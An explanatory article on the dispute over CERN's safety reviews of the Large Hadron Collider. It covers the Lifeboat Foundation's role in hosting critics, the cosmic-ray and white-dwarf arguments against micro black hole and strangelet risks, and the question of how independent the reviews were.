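# The Lifeboat Foundation and the dispute over CERN's safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider

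## What did the Lifeboat Foundation do about the Large Hadron Collider?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Around the time of its first start-up in September 2008, critics argued that it might destroy the Earth, and that CERN should not judge its safety because CERN wanted to run it. The Lifeboat Foundation, a small American nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, gave some of these critics a place to publish. It kept a web page on accelerator dangers, and from 2010 onward its blog published calls by contributors for an outside review. There is no known request for a review from the foundation itself, so citations that attribute the demand to the foundation are probably wrong.

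A Council of delegates from the member states governs CERN. The collider is housed in a 27-kilometre ring that crosses the Franco-Swiss border, and it smashes protons, or sometimes heavier nuclei, together head-on. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) puts its cost at €6.3 billion and its design energy at up to 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts) per collision. Fermilab, CERN's American counterpart, invited journalists to watch the first attempt to circulate a beam, on 10 September 2008, in a press release titled *U.S. scientists count down to LHC startup*. CERN raised the energy in steps over the following years, and most of the appeals on the Lifeboat blog came shortly before or after one of those steps.

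The critics mainly feared three events. One was the creation of a micro black hole, a hypothetical black hole far smaller than an atom, which the LHC could produce if certain theories with extra dimensions of space are right. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody has observed. The critics feared that it might instead survive, come to rest inside the Earth and consume the planet.

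Another concern was the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. The worry was that a single stable strangelet could convert the nuclei it touched into more strangelets, until the whole planet became a lump of very dense "strange" matter.

Vacuum decay would spread far beyond the Earth. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region of it into a lower one. That region would grow at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter in its way.

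Two groups had written safety reports for CERN before the collider started up. The LHC Safety Study Group wrote one in 2003, and the five physicists of the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG) published theirs as Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. Based on these reports, CERN maintained that the collisions present no danger because similar ones have long occurred in nature.

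### The foundation and its accelerator page

Eric Klien, who had been in the online dating business, founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002 in Gardnerville, Nevada, and still runs it as president and chairman. By the end of 2011 it had raised a little over $500,000 in total, most of which went to conferences and publications. Its advisory boards list more than 3,000 people, including several Nobel laureates. The writer Sonia Arrison, one of its advisers, called the group "basically a Website, that raises money for various things".

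An invitation to join a board could come by email. In *Missing the boat*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, published his reply turning one down. He was "honored (and surprised)" that Klien had asked him, but he distrusted predictions about specific future technologies, particularly the kind a science fiction writer would come up with. An adviser's name is therefore poor evidence that the adviser did anything or agreed with anything in particular on the site.

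The foundation organised its work into "shields". According to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006), it launched four programmes that August, on biological, information and nanotechnology threats and on space habitats, and planned eleven more, including an AntimatterShield. Its spokesman Philippe Van Nedervelde said governments and corporations thought only of the short term. A programme was often little more than a text. The nanotechnology programme got a fund in January 2008, eight months before the LHC's first beam. In *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), Van Nedervelde conceded that the foundation would not pay for orbiting laser platforms in the near future. The money was to go to a study by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas on whether ordinary temperatures might stop microscopic machines from consuming the biosphere. There is no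 sign of a similar fund for accelerators.

The Lifeboat Foundation's accelerator programme was a single page, *ParticleAcceleratorShield*, credited collectively to its Scientific Advisory Board. Its stated goal is to prevent accelerator "mishaps" and, where possible, to plan for surviving them. The mishaps it lists are vacuum collapse, a stable strangelet, artificial mini black holes and "mining the quantum vacuum", which it does not explain. It proposes no preventive measures. Much of the page reads as if it were written by people who like the collider. It links to films about the ATLAS detector and to a rap about the collider, and it describes the decay of a Higgs boson (the last undiscovered particle of the standard theory at the time) as something "virtually everybody hopes to see".

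The foundation makes its case for worry in a few paragraphs. It quotes CERN's assurance that any tiny black hole would quickly decay, and replies that Hawking radiation may not exist, citing two scientific papers by title without explaining what either argues. It then quotes two well-known writers on catastrophic risk. The British astronomer Martin Rees reports that some theorists have conjectured a runaway process that certain experiments could set off, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom reports other people's "speculations" that future accelerators might trigger vacuum decay. Neither passage mentions the LHC, and the foundation adds that neither man is "greatly concerned by this potential problem".

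After admitting that, the page argues that the LHC's runs would not be called experiments if their outcome were known beforehand. This is a weak argument. A physicist may not know which particles a collision will produce and still have good grounds for ruling out some results, just as a chemist trying a new reaction can be sure it will not set off a nuclear explosion. Whether CERN had such grounds is a question of physics, which the page does not discuss. It ends by asking readers for their thoughts.

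The Lifeboat Foundation later revised the text to record the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 and added a collision image from 2020, but it left the passages on danger unchanged. Neither version includes a request to CERN for an independent review or anything else.

### The calls on the blog

The demand for outside reviewers appeared on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, where many contributors could post. The earliest known call dates from 27 March 2010. An earlier one may well exist from the months around the collider's start-up, since the blog was running by 2007 and LHC-Kritik, a network of LHC critics that also called itself LHC-Critique, was active by September 2008.

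That was three days before CERN planned to collide protons at about three times the previous record energy. In *Critical Request to CERN Council and Member States on LHC Risks* (2010), LHC-Kritik and allied groups announced that they had written to the science ministers of CERN's member states and to the delegates on its Council. They opposed running the LHC under the existing conditions and called for a "neutral and multi-disciplinary" risk assessment, because in their view everyone who wrote the LSAG report was a physicist with a prior interest in seeing the machine run. They also wanted new experiments to check how closely natural high-energy collisions resemble the LHC's, and no large increase in energy until physicists had analysed the results from the previous level. According to the critics, the reply merely repeated that the existing safety work was sufficient.

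One of the six reader comments on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog compared the foundation to the League of Nations before the Second World War and called for a new organisation quickly. So at least one sympathetic reader had noticed that the foundation was hosting the protest but had not joined it.

Otto Rössler, a chaos researcher at the University of Tübingen, wrote far more often. He believed he had proved that black holes do not evaporate, and that one caught inside the Earth would shrink the planet to two centimetres within a few years. In *Summary of My Scientific Results on the LHC-Induced Danger to the Planet*, dated 14 January 2011, he asked German courts and the UN Security Council, among others, to rule that a "scientific safety conference" must meet before the LHC resumed in mid-February, or else to forbid the restart until it had met. He wrote that he had been asking for the conference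 since April 2008. He wanted it to find an error in his results, and thought a week of discussion might be enough.

The appeals grew more extreme during 2011. In May, Rössler (2011), in *Who can prove that my Telemach theorem is false?*, put the chance of the Earth's destruction at 8 percent if the experiment continued. In a companion post, he asked the US Congress to investigate American physics organisations and science media for ignoring him. In another 2011 post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, he insisted that he requested "nothing but" the conference, and a commenter added that an outside safety review should be a top priority for the international community. In November, *CERN: Stop Representing Anti-Science!* (2011) accused CERN of behaving unscientifically by refusing to cite its critics.

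LHC-Critique returned in February 2012, in a much calmer tone. At its annual planning meeting in Chamonix, CERN had just decided to raise the energy from 3.5 to 4 TeV per beam that year and then shut the machine down for an upgrade to 7 TeV. LHC-Critique's *CERN plans Mega-particle collider* (2012), a press release with an open letter to CERN's management and scientists, asked for a neutral, multidisciplinary assessment before any upgrade. It proposed that both CERN and the critics take part, and reported that a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe had shown interest in cooperating. In a second release, at Easter, LHC-Critique asked CERN's member states, the United Nations or private funds to pay for such a study.

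In the discussion under the February letter, a reader named Bill Johnson pointed out that the critics were making two different arguments: Rössler claimed to know the risk and wanted the LHC off until someone refuted him, while others held that nobody knew the risk and that CERN should stop until experts had assessed it. LHC-Critique answered that it had never favoured any specific theory of danger. Tom Kerwick, an engineer who had written on collider risk, described a third position, that a conference should go ahead as a matter of due diligence while the experiments continued. Johnson agreed with him and said CERN was reluctant because the people calling loudest for a conference had also gone to court to shut the machine down.

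For a few weeks that spring, it looked as though the foundation might become involved. In about April 2012, its blog carried a post titled "I would be Grateful to Be Allowed to Speak at the CERN-Lifeboat Conference", unsigned but unmistakably in Rössler's voice. He suggested that CERN choose most of the speakers, who should be high-ranking and "not necessarily on their payroll", and he wanted places for Walter Wagner and Markus Goritschnig, two other LHC critics. The title implies that a conference was already planned, but no announcement of one by CERN or the foundation is known. Soon afterwards the same writer, judging by the style, reported on the blog that, as far as he had been told, no organisation was planning any immediate safety discussion with CERN. In mid-May, in the comments under *Rossler-Cook versus Hawking and the CERN Detectors*, Rössler was still begging for a conference,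 which almost certainly never took place.

The Lifeboat Foundation came closest to taking an official position that same spring, when a web administrator put a notice on several of the blog posts in Rössler's voice, including one that accused two physicists and CERN's director of scientific fraud. According to the notice, the contribution "does not reflect the views of the Lifeboat Foundation" but "individual sentiment". After a professor complained about obscene attacks on CERN, the administrator also cleaned up the offending posts. He apologised to Rössler, objected to a passage that likened CERN to "urinating soldiers", and told him to "clean up your act". LHC-Critique's releases from those weeks carried no such notice, which hardly amounts to an endorsement.

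The administrator signed only as "Tom". He was very probably Kerwick, since Rössler complained at about this time that his friend Tom Kerwick "innocently censors my best blogs". If so, the man who disowned Rössler on the foundation's behalf himself favoured a safety conference, and had come to think that the danger Rössler described did not exist. Rössler told a commenter that he had no authority on the site.

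Other contributors held other views. One argued that Rössler's own theorem, if correct, would show that the Earth is safe, and regretted that the quarrel was crowding out other subjects. Clark Matthews, in an essay for the centenary of the *Titanic*, listed CERN's operations alongside asteroids and monetary policy as matters that call for prudent planning. The unsigned *Risk Assessment is Hard (computationally and otherwise)* describes the foundation as an "umbrella organization" whose members need not agree on which risks matter. That description fits the blog and explains why a post there cannot be taken as the foundation's position.

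LHC-Critique kept using the site after Rössler's busiest period. When CERN restarted the collider in 2015 at roughly double its earlier energy, the network protested in *CERN-Critics: LHC restart is a sad day for science and humanity!*, on much the same grounds as before. Its post of 19 January 2019, *Why it is dangerous to build ever larger big bang machines*, made a more general argument against CERN's plan for a 100-kilometre successor costing about €24 billion. The network suggested that astronomers might have found no trace of other civilisations because every technical civilisation would build colliders, and some unforeseen effect at a certain energy might wipe it out. Since this argument does not depend on any theory of black holes or strangelets, no calculation about either could answer it. LHC-Critique left the decision to the member states that fund CERN and asked how far their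 citizens were willing to go. It did not request a safety review in the post.

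## How did CERN argue that the collisions were safe, and did the argument hold?

CERN argued mainly that nature has produced the same kind of collisions for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars where they happen. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit these bodies with more energy than the LHC can reach. In this simple form, the argument fails for one kind of micro black hole. Two physicists fixed this flaw in 2008 with a longer argument about dead stars. Their argument has held up well, although one objection to it seems never to have been answered directly.

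CERN's management asked for both safety reports. Six physicists wrote the first, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). Only one of them, Peter Sonderegger, worked at CERN; the others came from Saclay, the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, and the universities of Aarhus, Oxford and Heidelberg. In their 14-page report, they found "no basis for any conceivable threat" from black holes or strangelets, as Physics World later reported. By contrast, four of the five members of the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), which wrote the 2008 report, belonged to CERN's theory division (John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann). The fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. LSAG reached the same conclusion as the 2003 group.

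### Counting cosmic rays

The LHC is designed to collide 7 TeV protons head-on, so all 14 TeV is available to make new particles. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To match the LHC, it needs an energy of E ≈ s/(2m), where s is the square of the collision energy and m is the proton's mass-energy, about 0.00094 TeV. That gives 14²/(2 × 0.00094), or roughly 100,000 TeV (10^17 eV). Physicists have observed cosmic rays about a thousand times more energetic than this.

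Such rays rarely strike any one spot, and Ellis and colleagues used a measured rate of 5 × 10^-14 per square centimetre per second. But the Earth's surface area is 5 × 10^18 square centimetres, so about 250,000 arrive every second, and more than 3 × 10^22 have arrived since the planet formed. The LHC was planned to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two largest detectors. On these figures, cosmic rays have already repeated the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area. CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, a summary for the public, puts the Earth's figure at a million, but this tenfold difference does not affect the argument.

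The count assumes that every cosmic ray is a single proton. A heavier nucleus splits its energy among its protons and neutrons, so fewer of the resulting collisions reach LHC energy. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) allowed for this by dividing the total, about 10^22, by the number of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. If every ray were an iron nucleus, which has 56, the Earth would still have had about a thousand times as many collisions as the LHC was due to make.

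For vacuum decay, the safety argument rests almost entirely on the number of cosmic-ray collisions that have already occurred. A bubble of new vacuum would spread wherever it started, however fast the particles that made it were moving. Ellis and colleagues point out that if such collisions could create these bubbles, they would have swallowed large parts of the visible universe long ago. This evidence could be biased, because nobody could be alive to observe a region where this had happened. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed that problem in 2005 by using the Earth's age. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that catastrophes of this kind happen less than about once in a billion years.

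### The black holes that would get away

For black holes, the speed of the collision products matters. A cosmic ray brings all the momentum to the collision, so anything heavy it creates moves at nearly the speed of light. At the LHC, the momenta of the two beams cancel, so some of the products can be slow. The LSAG report acknowledges this difference.

Matter slows any charged particle in a well-understood way, so an electrically charged black hole would not travel far. Giddings and Mangano estimated that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. Both bodies have survived, so charged black holes are harmless. A neutral black hole would interact only through its gravity. It would hit roughly one particle on its way through the Earth and continue into space, and the Sun could not hold it either. The critics were therefore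 right that the survival of the Earth and the Sun is no evidence about neutral black holes, and that the LHC might make one slow enough to stay in the Earth.

Most LHC black holes would move faster than the 11 kilometres per second needed to leave the Earth, because the quarks that collide inside two protons seldom carry equal momentum. In the cases that Giddings and Mangano tabulated, the chance of capture ranges from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 50,000.

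The dangerous kind of black hole, one that becomes neutral but never evaporates, would also be strange. Physicists expect a charged black hole to lose its charge by creating pairs of particles in its intense electric field, a process that relies on much the same quantum principles as evaporation by Hawking radiation. The dangerous black hole would have to obey those principles when it lost its charge but break them by not evaporating. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens, but they could not strictly exclude it, so they looked for evidence that did not depend on ruling it out.

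### The evidence from dead stars

The LSAG report's argument about stable black holes comes from a paper by Steven Giddings, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Mangano, a member of LSAG. For the sake of argument, they accepted the critics' assumptions that the LHC can make black holes and that these are neutral and never evaporate. They then calculated how fast one would grow inside the Earth, choosing the fastest growth wherever they were unsure.

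A newly formed black hole is far smaller than an atomic nucleus and absorbs only what comes extremely close. It grows faster once its gravity can pull a nucleus away from the electrical forces that hold the nucleus in place. When its reach exceeds the size of an atom, the surrounding matter flows in like a fluid.

How long this takes depends on the extra dimensions. The LHC can make a black hole only if gravity is far stronger than usual at very short distances, and gravity must return to its usual strength beyond some crossover distance. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (a couple of hundred times the radius of an atom), the much weaker ordinary gravity takes over while the black hole is still microscopic, and the black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth. If the crossover distance is greater, the Earth might last only tens or hundreds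 of thousands of years.

To rule out those cases, Giddings and Mangano studied white dwarfs, burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. Cosmic rays would create the same black holes there, moving at the same speeds, but a black hole crossing a white dwarf has to get through about a million times as much matter as one crossing the Earth. They calculated that a white dwarf of one solar mass would stop even a 14 TeV black hole if space-time has five or six dimensions, and that with seven dimensions the star would need to be about 10 percent heavier.

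The stars must also receive enough cosmic rays. A strong magnetic field drains energy from incoming particles, so the argument relies only on white dwarfs with weak fields. Even if all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, such a star would collect more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. A single black hole would consume the star roughly 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth.

| Dimensions of space-time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Time to consume a dense star |
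|---|---|---|
| 5, with the largest extra dimension then allowed | about 300,000 years | years to decades (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | at most a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | about 6 billion years | at most 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | about 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

Giddings and Mangano list eight white dwarfs that are heavy, weakly magnetic and old. One of them, WD1236-495, has 1.1 times the Sun's mass and is at least a billion years old. If the LHC could make black holes that threaten the Earth, this star should have disappeared long ago.

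Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further but less certain check. Their magnetic fields are so strong that Giddings and Mangano had to rely on indirect routes, such as a cosmic ray that strikes a companion star and makes a neutral black hole, which then flies into the neutron star. This uncertainty matters little for safety, because neutron stars are the sole check only when there are eight or more dimensions, and black holes would then grow too slowly inside the Earth to do harm.

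At least one person close to the protest, Tom Kerwick, accepted the white-dwarf argument but continued to want a safety conference. The two positions are consistent, since a person can think a calculation is correct and still want outsiders to check it.

### Objections from the critics

The most common objection was that Hawking radiation may not exist, as the Lifeboat Foundation's accelerator page suggested. Hawking's original derivation does use physics outside the range where it is known to work. Giddings and Mangano quote a talk by the physicist William Unruh, who thought the derivation "shaky" but the effect "almost certainly right", because fluids in which sound has a horizon show a close analogue. They also argue more generally that if quarks can combine into a black hole, the black hole should be able to decay back into quarks, since no conservation law forbids it, and should do so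 in about 10^-27 seconds. The white-dwarf argument already assumes that Hawking radiation does not exist, so disproving the radiation would not affect it.

Otto Rössler's theorem was a version of the same objection. He argued that light from a black hole's horizon takes forever to reach a distant observer, that the horizon is therefore infinitely far away, and that no radiation can come from it. Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, and the physicist Domenico Giulini examined the claim. According to CERN, they found that Rössler had misunderstood the Schwarzschild metric (the standard description of space and time around a black hole) and had relied on a theory of gravity disproved in 1915. They concluded that the argument is neither valid nor self-consistent. Even if black holes did last forever, Rössler would still have needed to explain why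 they would grow so fast in the Earth but not destroy white dwarfs. His estimate of a few years for this growth is thousands of times shorter than the worst case in Giddings and Mangano's calculation.

A more serious challenge came a month before the first beam. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) proposed a black hole that evaporates slowly when small and radiates more strongly as it grows. In his example, it reaches about one kilogram within milliseconds of settling in the Earth. Its radiation then pushes surrounding matter away hard enough to stop the black hole growing, but it keeps emitting 5 × 10^16 watts, equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb every second. Near the surface, it would devastate CERN and its surroundings. In a white dwarf, the same object would be far too faint to notice and would take longer than the age of the universe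 to consume the star. If Plaga was right, the survival of white dwarfs could not rule out such a black hole.

Within three weeks, Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga's figure was 10^23 times too large. By the usual formula, a black hole as wide as the one in his example emits about a tenth of a microwatt. Although Plaga had assumed that the radiation is weaker than usual, his result was vastly stronger. They traced the error to his use of a formula for black holes in ordinary four-dimensional space-time. Under that formula, an object of the mass he considered would be at least 10^14 times narrower than he supposed.

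In a revised version, Plaga denied making an error. He said he had taken his formula from a 2002 model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which the power rises with the mass, while his critics had insisted on the standard treatment. This may clear him of an algebraic error, but it does not explain why a model meant to suppress the radiation should increase it enormously just where it becomes dangerous. Casadio and Harms, writing with a colleague in 2009, argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga replied that they had assumed a small extra dimension without justifying it. The outcome depends on a mass that the model does not fix. Plaga calculated that, under one of their methods for estimating it, growth becomes catastrophic if the extra dimension is larger than about 15 micrometres, and experiments still allowed sizes up to 44. Under another method, which they had also called possible,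 growth is catastrophic at any reasonable size. His scenario therefore depended on a disputed formula and an estimate of the mass that nobody could settle.

Plaga's other objection is simpler and, I think, better.

Giddings and Mangano trusted their calculations only for black holes with at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong. Lighter ones might also form, and nobody knows how to predict their behaviour. If they interacted with matter less than expected, they might pass through white dwarfs as they do through the Earth. Plaga notes that in one case a reduction of less than a factor of ten would be enough. The published reply does not address this point. The Earth would also be less likely to capture such black holes, which weakens the objection but does not fully answer it.

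As precautions, Plaga also suggested raising the energy by no more than about a factor of two at a time and setting the detectors to look for dangerous events as well as interesting ones. CERN's first big step, to 7 TeV in 2010, was larger than that, but its later steps, to 8, 13 and 13.6 TeV, were smaller.

Physicists have to redo the white-dwarf argument for any more powerful machine, because heavier black holes are harder to stop. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) does this for a proposed 100 TeV collider, but the exclusion it reports covers only charged black holes, which were always easier to rule out. LHC-Critique's worry about a much larger successor is therefore better founded than its worry about the LHC.

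### Strangelets

The main argument against strangelets is that the collisions are too hot for them to form. A strangelet, like a nucleus, would be weakly bound, and a temperature of a few tens of billions of degrees would break it apart. Collisions between heavy nuclei reach more than a trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of making a strangelet there to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. A strangelet also needs a dense supply of protons and neutrons to form, and the surplus of these over their antiparticles becomes more dilute as the collision energy rises. Both effects make strangelets less likely at the LHC than at lower-energy colliders.

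Evidence for this came from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The proportions of the particles it produced, including rare ones with three strange quarks, matched those expected from a simple furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. The data counted against a proposal by some theorists that the hot matter might "distil" strange quarks as it cooled, and direct searches found no strangelets.

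The LHC being safer than RHIC is reassuring only if RHIC was safe, and the argument that it was again relies on cosmic rays. The Moon has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei from space have been striking iron in its surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. This argument assumes that iron collisions resemble those of gold or lead, and that some of the resulting strangelets would survive slowing down in lunar rock. RHIC's later collisions of copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, supported the first assumption, and the particle speeds measured at RHIC supported the second.

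The LHC's own heavy-ion collisions then allowed a direct test. LSAG had estimated that producing one ordinary nucleus of ten particles from this heat would take a thousand LHCs running for the lifetime of the universe, and a strangelet should be harder to make. In 2011 it published an addendum that, according to CERN, used the first LHC data to confirm the key ingredients of the estimate. LHC data support this argument more strongly than they ever supported the black-hole argument, because the furnace model makes predictions about ordinary particles that physicists can check.

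### What the LHC has found

A micro black hole that evaporated would produce a spray of energetic particles. ATLAS and CMS, the LHC's two largest experiments, have searched for such sprays since 2010 and have reported no black holes. In results published in 2018, CMS excluded them up to masses of about 10 TeV in some models. But these searches cover only black holes that evaporate. The safety concern was about stable ones, and a stable, neutral black hole would pass out of the detector unseen.

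Searches for missing momentum are more relevant. In 2021 ATLAS reported that if extra dimensions are flat, gravity becomes strong only above roughly 6 to 11 TeV, depending on the number of extra dimensions. If a black hole needs three times that energy to form, as Giddings and Mangano assumed, the LHC cannot make one. However, the limit does not cover the strongly curved extra dimension in Plaga's scenario, and Plaga questioned the factor of three.

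The LHC has also run for years without harming anyone. That counts against Plaga's bomb and Rössler's forecast of destruction within a few years, provided the Earth had captured a black hole. It is very weak evidence against a black hole that grows slowly. In the worst cases that Giddings and Mangano calculated, a black hole captured in 2010 would need tens of thousands of years to consume the planet, and nobody would have noticed it yet. White dwarfs have been exposed to cosmic rays for hundreds of millions of years or more, and a black hole would consume them much faster. Their survival is also better evidence than the Earth's, because astronomers would still be here to see white dwarfs vanishing, but nobody could report the Earth's destruction.

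## Was CERN's review independent enough?

CERN was very probably right that the collider was safe, but outsiders had less reason to trust its review than they should have had. Journal referees and CERN's own scientific advisers examined the safety case before the first collisions. But CERN assigned nobody to try to refute it, and nobody it consulted estimated the chance that the whole argument contained a mistake.

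### The checks CERN had

Both safety papers appeared in physics journals. Mangano's slides, *Black Holes at the LHC*, list *Physical Review D* for his paper with Giddings and *Journal of Physics G* for the LSAG report. Peer review was probably the most independent check, since journals normally choose their own referees. But referees decide whether a paper is sound enough to publish, not whether a laboratory should run a machine or how much risk the public should bear.

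The other check came from the Scientific Policy Committee, which advises CERN's Council. The Council's president asked the committee for an "independent opinion", according to the catalogue entry for CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* (2008). Five committee members formed a panel. The American law professor Eric Johnson names them in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) as Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. 't Hooft had won a Nobel Prize in physics. On 20 June 2008 CERN (2008) announced that the panel had endorsed the safety report and that all 20 members of the committee had approved its conclusion.

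CERN describes the committee as "a group of external scientists". Its members did not work for CERN's management, but they had ties to the project. CERN's *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008) records that, at the same session, the Council asked the committee to examine plans for the collider's heavy-ion runs and extended the terms of Cavalli-Sforza and Webber by six months, for administrative reasons. The committee was also setting up a panel on the scientific case for an upgraded LHC. So the people who checked the machine's safety were appointed by its owners and were helping to plan its future. This is a poor arrangement for a safety review, though it is normal for scientific advice.

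Outsiders also had little time to review the papers, because CERN released them only after the committee had approved them, about twelve weeks before the first beam. Plaintiffs in a Hawaii lawsuit had asked for four to six months to study the report. Plaga took about seven weeks to produce the most serious criticism of it.

Each group stated the conclusion with more certainty than the one before. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. LSAG wrote that they "present no conceivable danger", and the committee excluded "any possibility" of danger and called LSAG's work a "proof". Johnson, who traced these changes, also accuses the committee of misdescribing the evidence by citing the survival of the Sun. He is only partly right, since the Sun's survival is evidence about charged black holes. The growing certainty is harder to excuse, because a reviewer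 should look for doubts that the authors missed.

### The reviewers' interests

LHC-Critique complained that everyone who wrote the LSAG report was a physicist with an interest in seeing the collider run. This is close to true. Johnson notes that CERN had presented the 2003 group as independent but never presented LSAG that way. He counts no outsiders in LSAG, because the first version of its report listed even Igor Tkachev with a CERN affiliation, which a revision in September 2008 removed. Cartlidge counts one outsider. Giddings had no post at CERN when he and Mangano wrote their paper, but in 2006 CERN had granted him a visiting position, which he took up in 2009.

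Johnson worries that physicists could honestly deceive themselves about the danger, even though they live on the Earth too and would not knowingly destroy it for their careers. He draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Someone who has spent twenty years on a machine has a strong motive to dismiss any sign that it is dangerous, and billions already spent make the motive stronger.

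The critics' best evidence came from John Ellis, a member of LSAG, who told Cartlidge that there was "no scientific motivation for these reviews" and that they were "a foregone conclusion", although the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its case. Ellis may have been stating a well-founded belief, but a person who regards the result as settled is unlikely to search hard for a mistake.

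CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, answered that the safety analyses had passed rigorous review and that the Council, which must endorse all of CERN's operations, represents 20 member states. Those states have some reason to be careful because they have populations to protect, but they had also paid for the collider.

A protester who wants to find danger is as likely to choose convenient assumptions as a physicist who wants to find safety. An independent review would therefore have to exclude both or hear from both.

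The complaint that all the authors were physicists is weaker, because nobody else could have calculated how a black hole grows. But other experts could have checked parts of the case. Astronomers could have checked the white dwarf data, for example. The data on five of the eight stars came from a single 2007 paper, and the astronomers who wrote it probably didn't expect it to be used to judge a collider's safety. A risk analyst could have asked how often arguments of this length turn out to be wrong.

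LHC-Critique's open letter of February 2012 cites the Australian risk researcher Mark Leggett as concluding that CERN met "less than a fifth" of the criteria for a modern risk assessment. The group does not list the criteria or explain how Leggett scored them, and without those details the figure is of little use. An assessment could fail many such criteria because it did not consult the public or publish an emergency plan, and still be right about the physics. Meeting most of them would not rule out a fatal error either. At most, the score supports the claim that CERN's review was a physics paper and not a full risk assessment, which is already clear from the review itself.

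### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even disinterested authors make mistakes. In *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only if its own argument is sound. To get the actual probability, one has to add the risk that remains if the argument is flawed:

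P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the probability if it is not.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. Multiplying those last two figures gives a risk of one in ten million from a flawed argument alone. The total risk is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

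The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, but its inputs are hard to choose. Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds: a wrong theory, a wrong model of the situation, and a slip in the calculation. They give examples of each. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction of lithium out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the Earth's age because nobody then knew about radioactive heating.

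"Probing the Improbable" takes its error rates mainly from medicine. One statistical model suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. These figures show that careful people often make mistakes, but they are only a rough guide to the chance of error in a physics paper that many hostile readers have examined. Most mistakes in such a paper would also not change its conclusion.

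The probability of disaster if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be. The table varies only this probability and keeps the other two inputs from the example above. Expected deaths equal the total risk multiplied by the 6.5 billion people then alive.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths |
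|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 1 in a billion | about 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million | about 660 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in a million | about 6,500 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 65,000 |

Ord and colleagues used a limit of 1,000 expected deaths as an illustration. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the collider would meet that limit only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the LSAG report should not be the final word.

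Giddings and Mangano did not rely on the white-dwarf argument alone. They also had reasons to expect that black holes would decay, and that any stable ones would keep their charge and so be harmless. If the white-dwarf argument is wrong, the other two still make disaster very unlikely, and all three are much less likely to fail together than a single argument is to fail. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore adds less to the estimated risk of disaster. Ord and colleagues accept that the three arguments are stronger in combination, but they do not work out how much this should lower the risk, and nobody else seems to have done so convincingly.

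When Ord presented the idea at a conference in Oxford, Mangano protested that he could apply such an estimate "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that it should apply only to experiments that threaten human existence, but he could not think of another example when asked. Ord's paper has a better answer. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out because neither has a plausible mechanism. Physicists had, however, published proposed mechanisms by which the LHC could cause a catastrophe.

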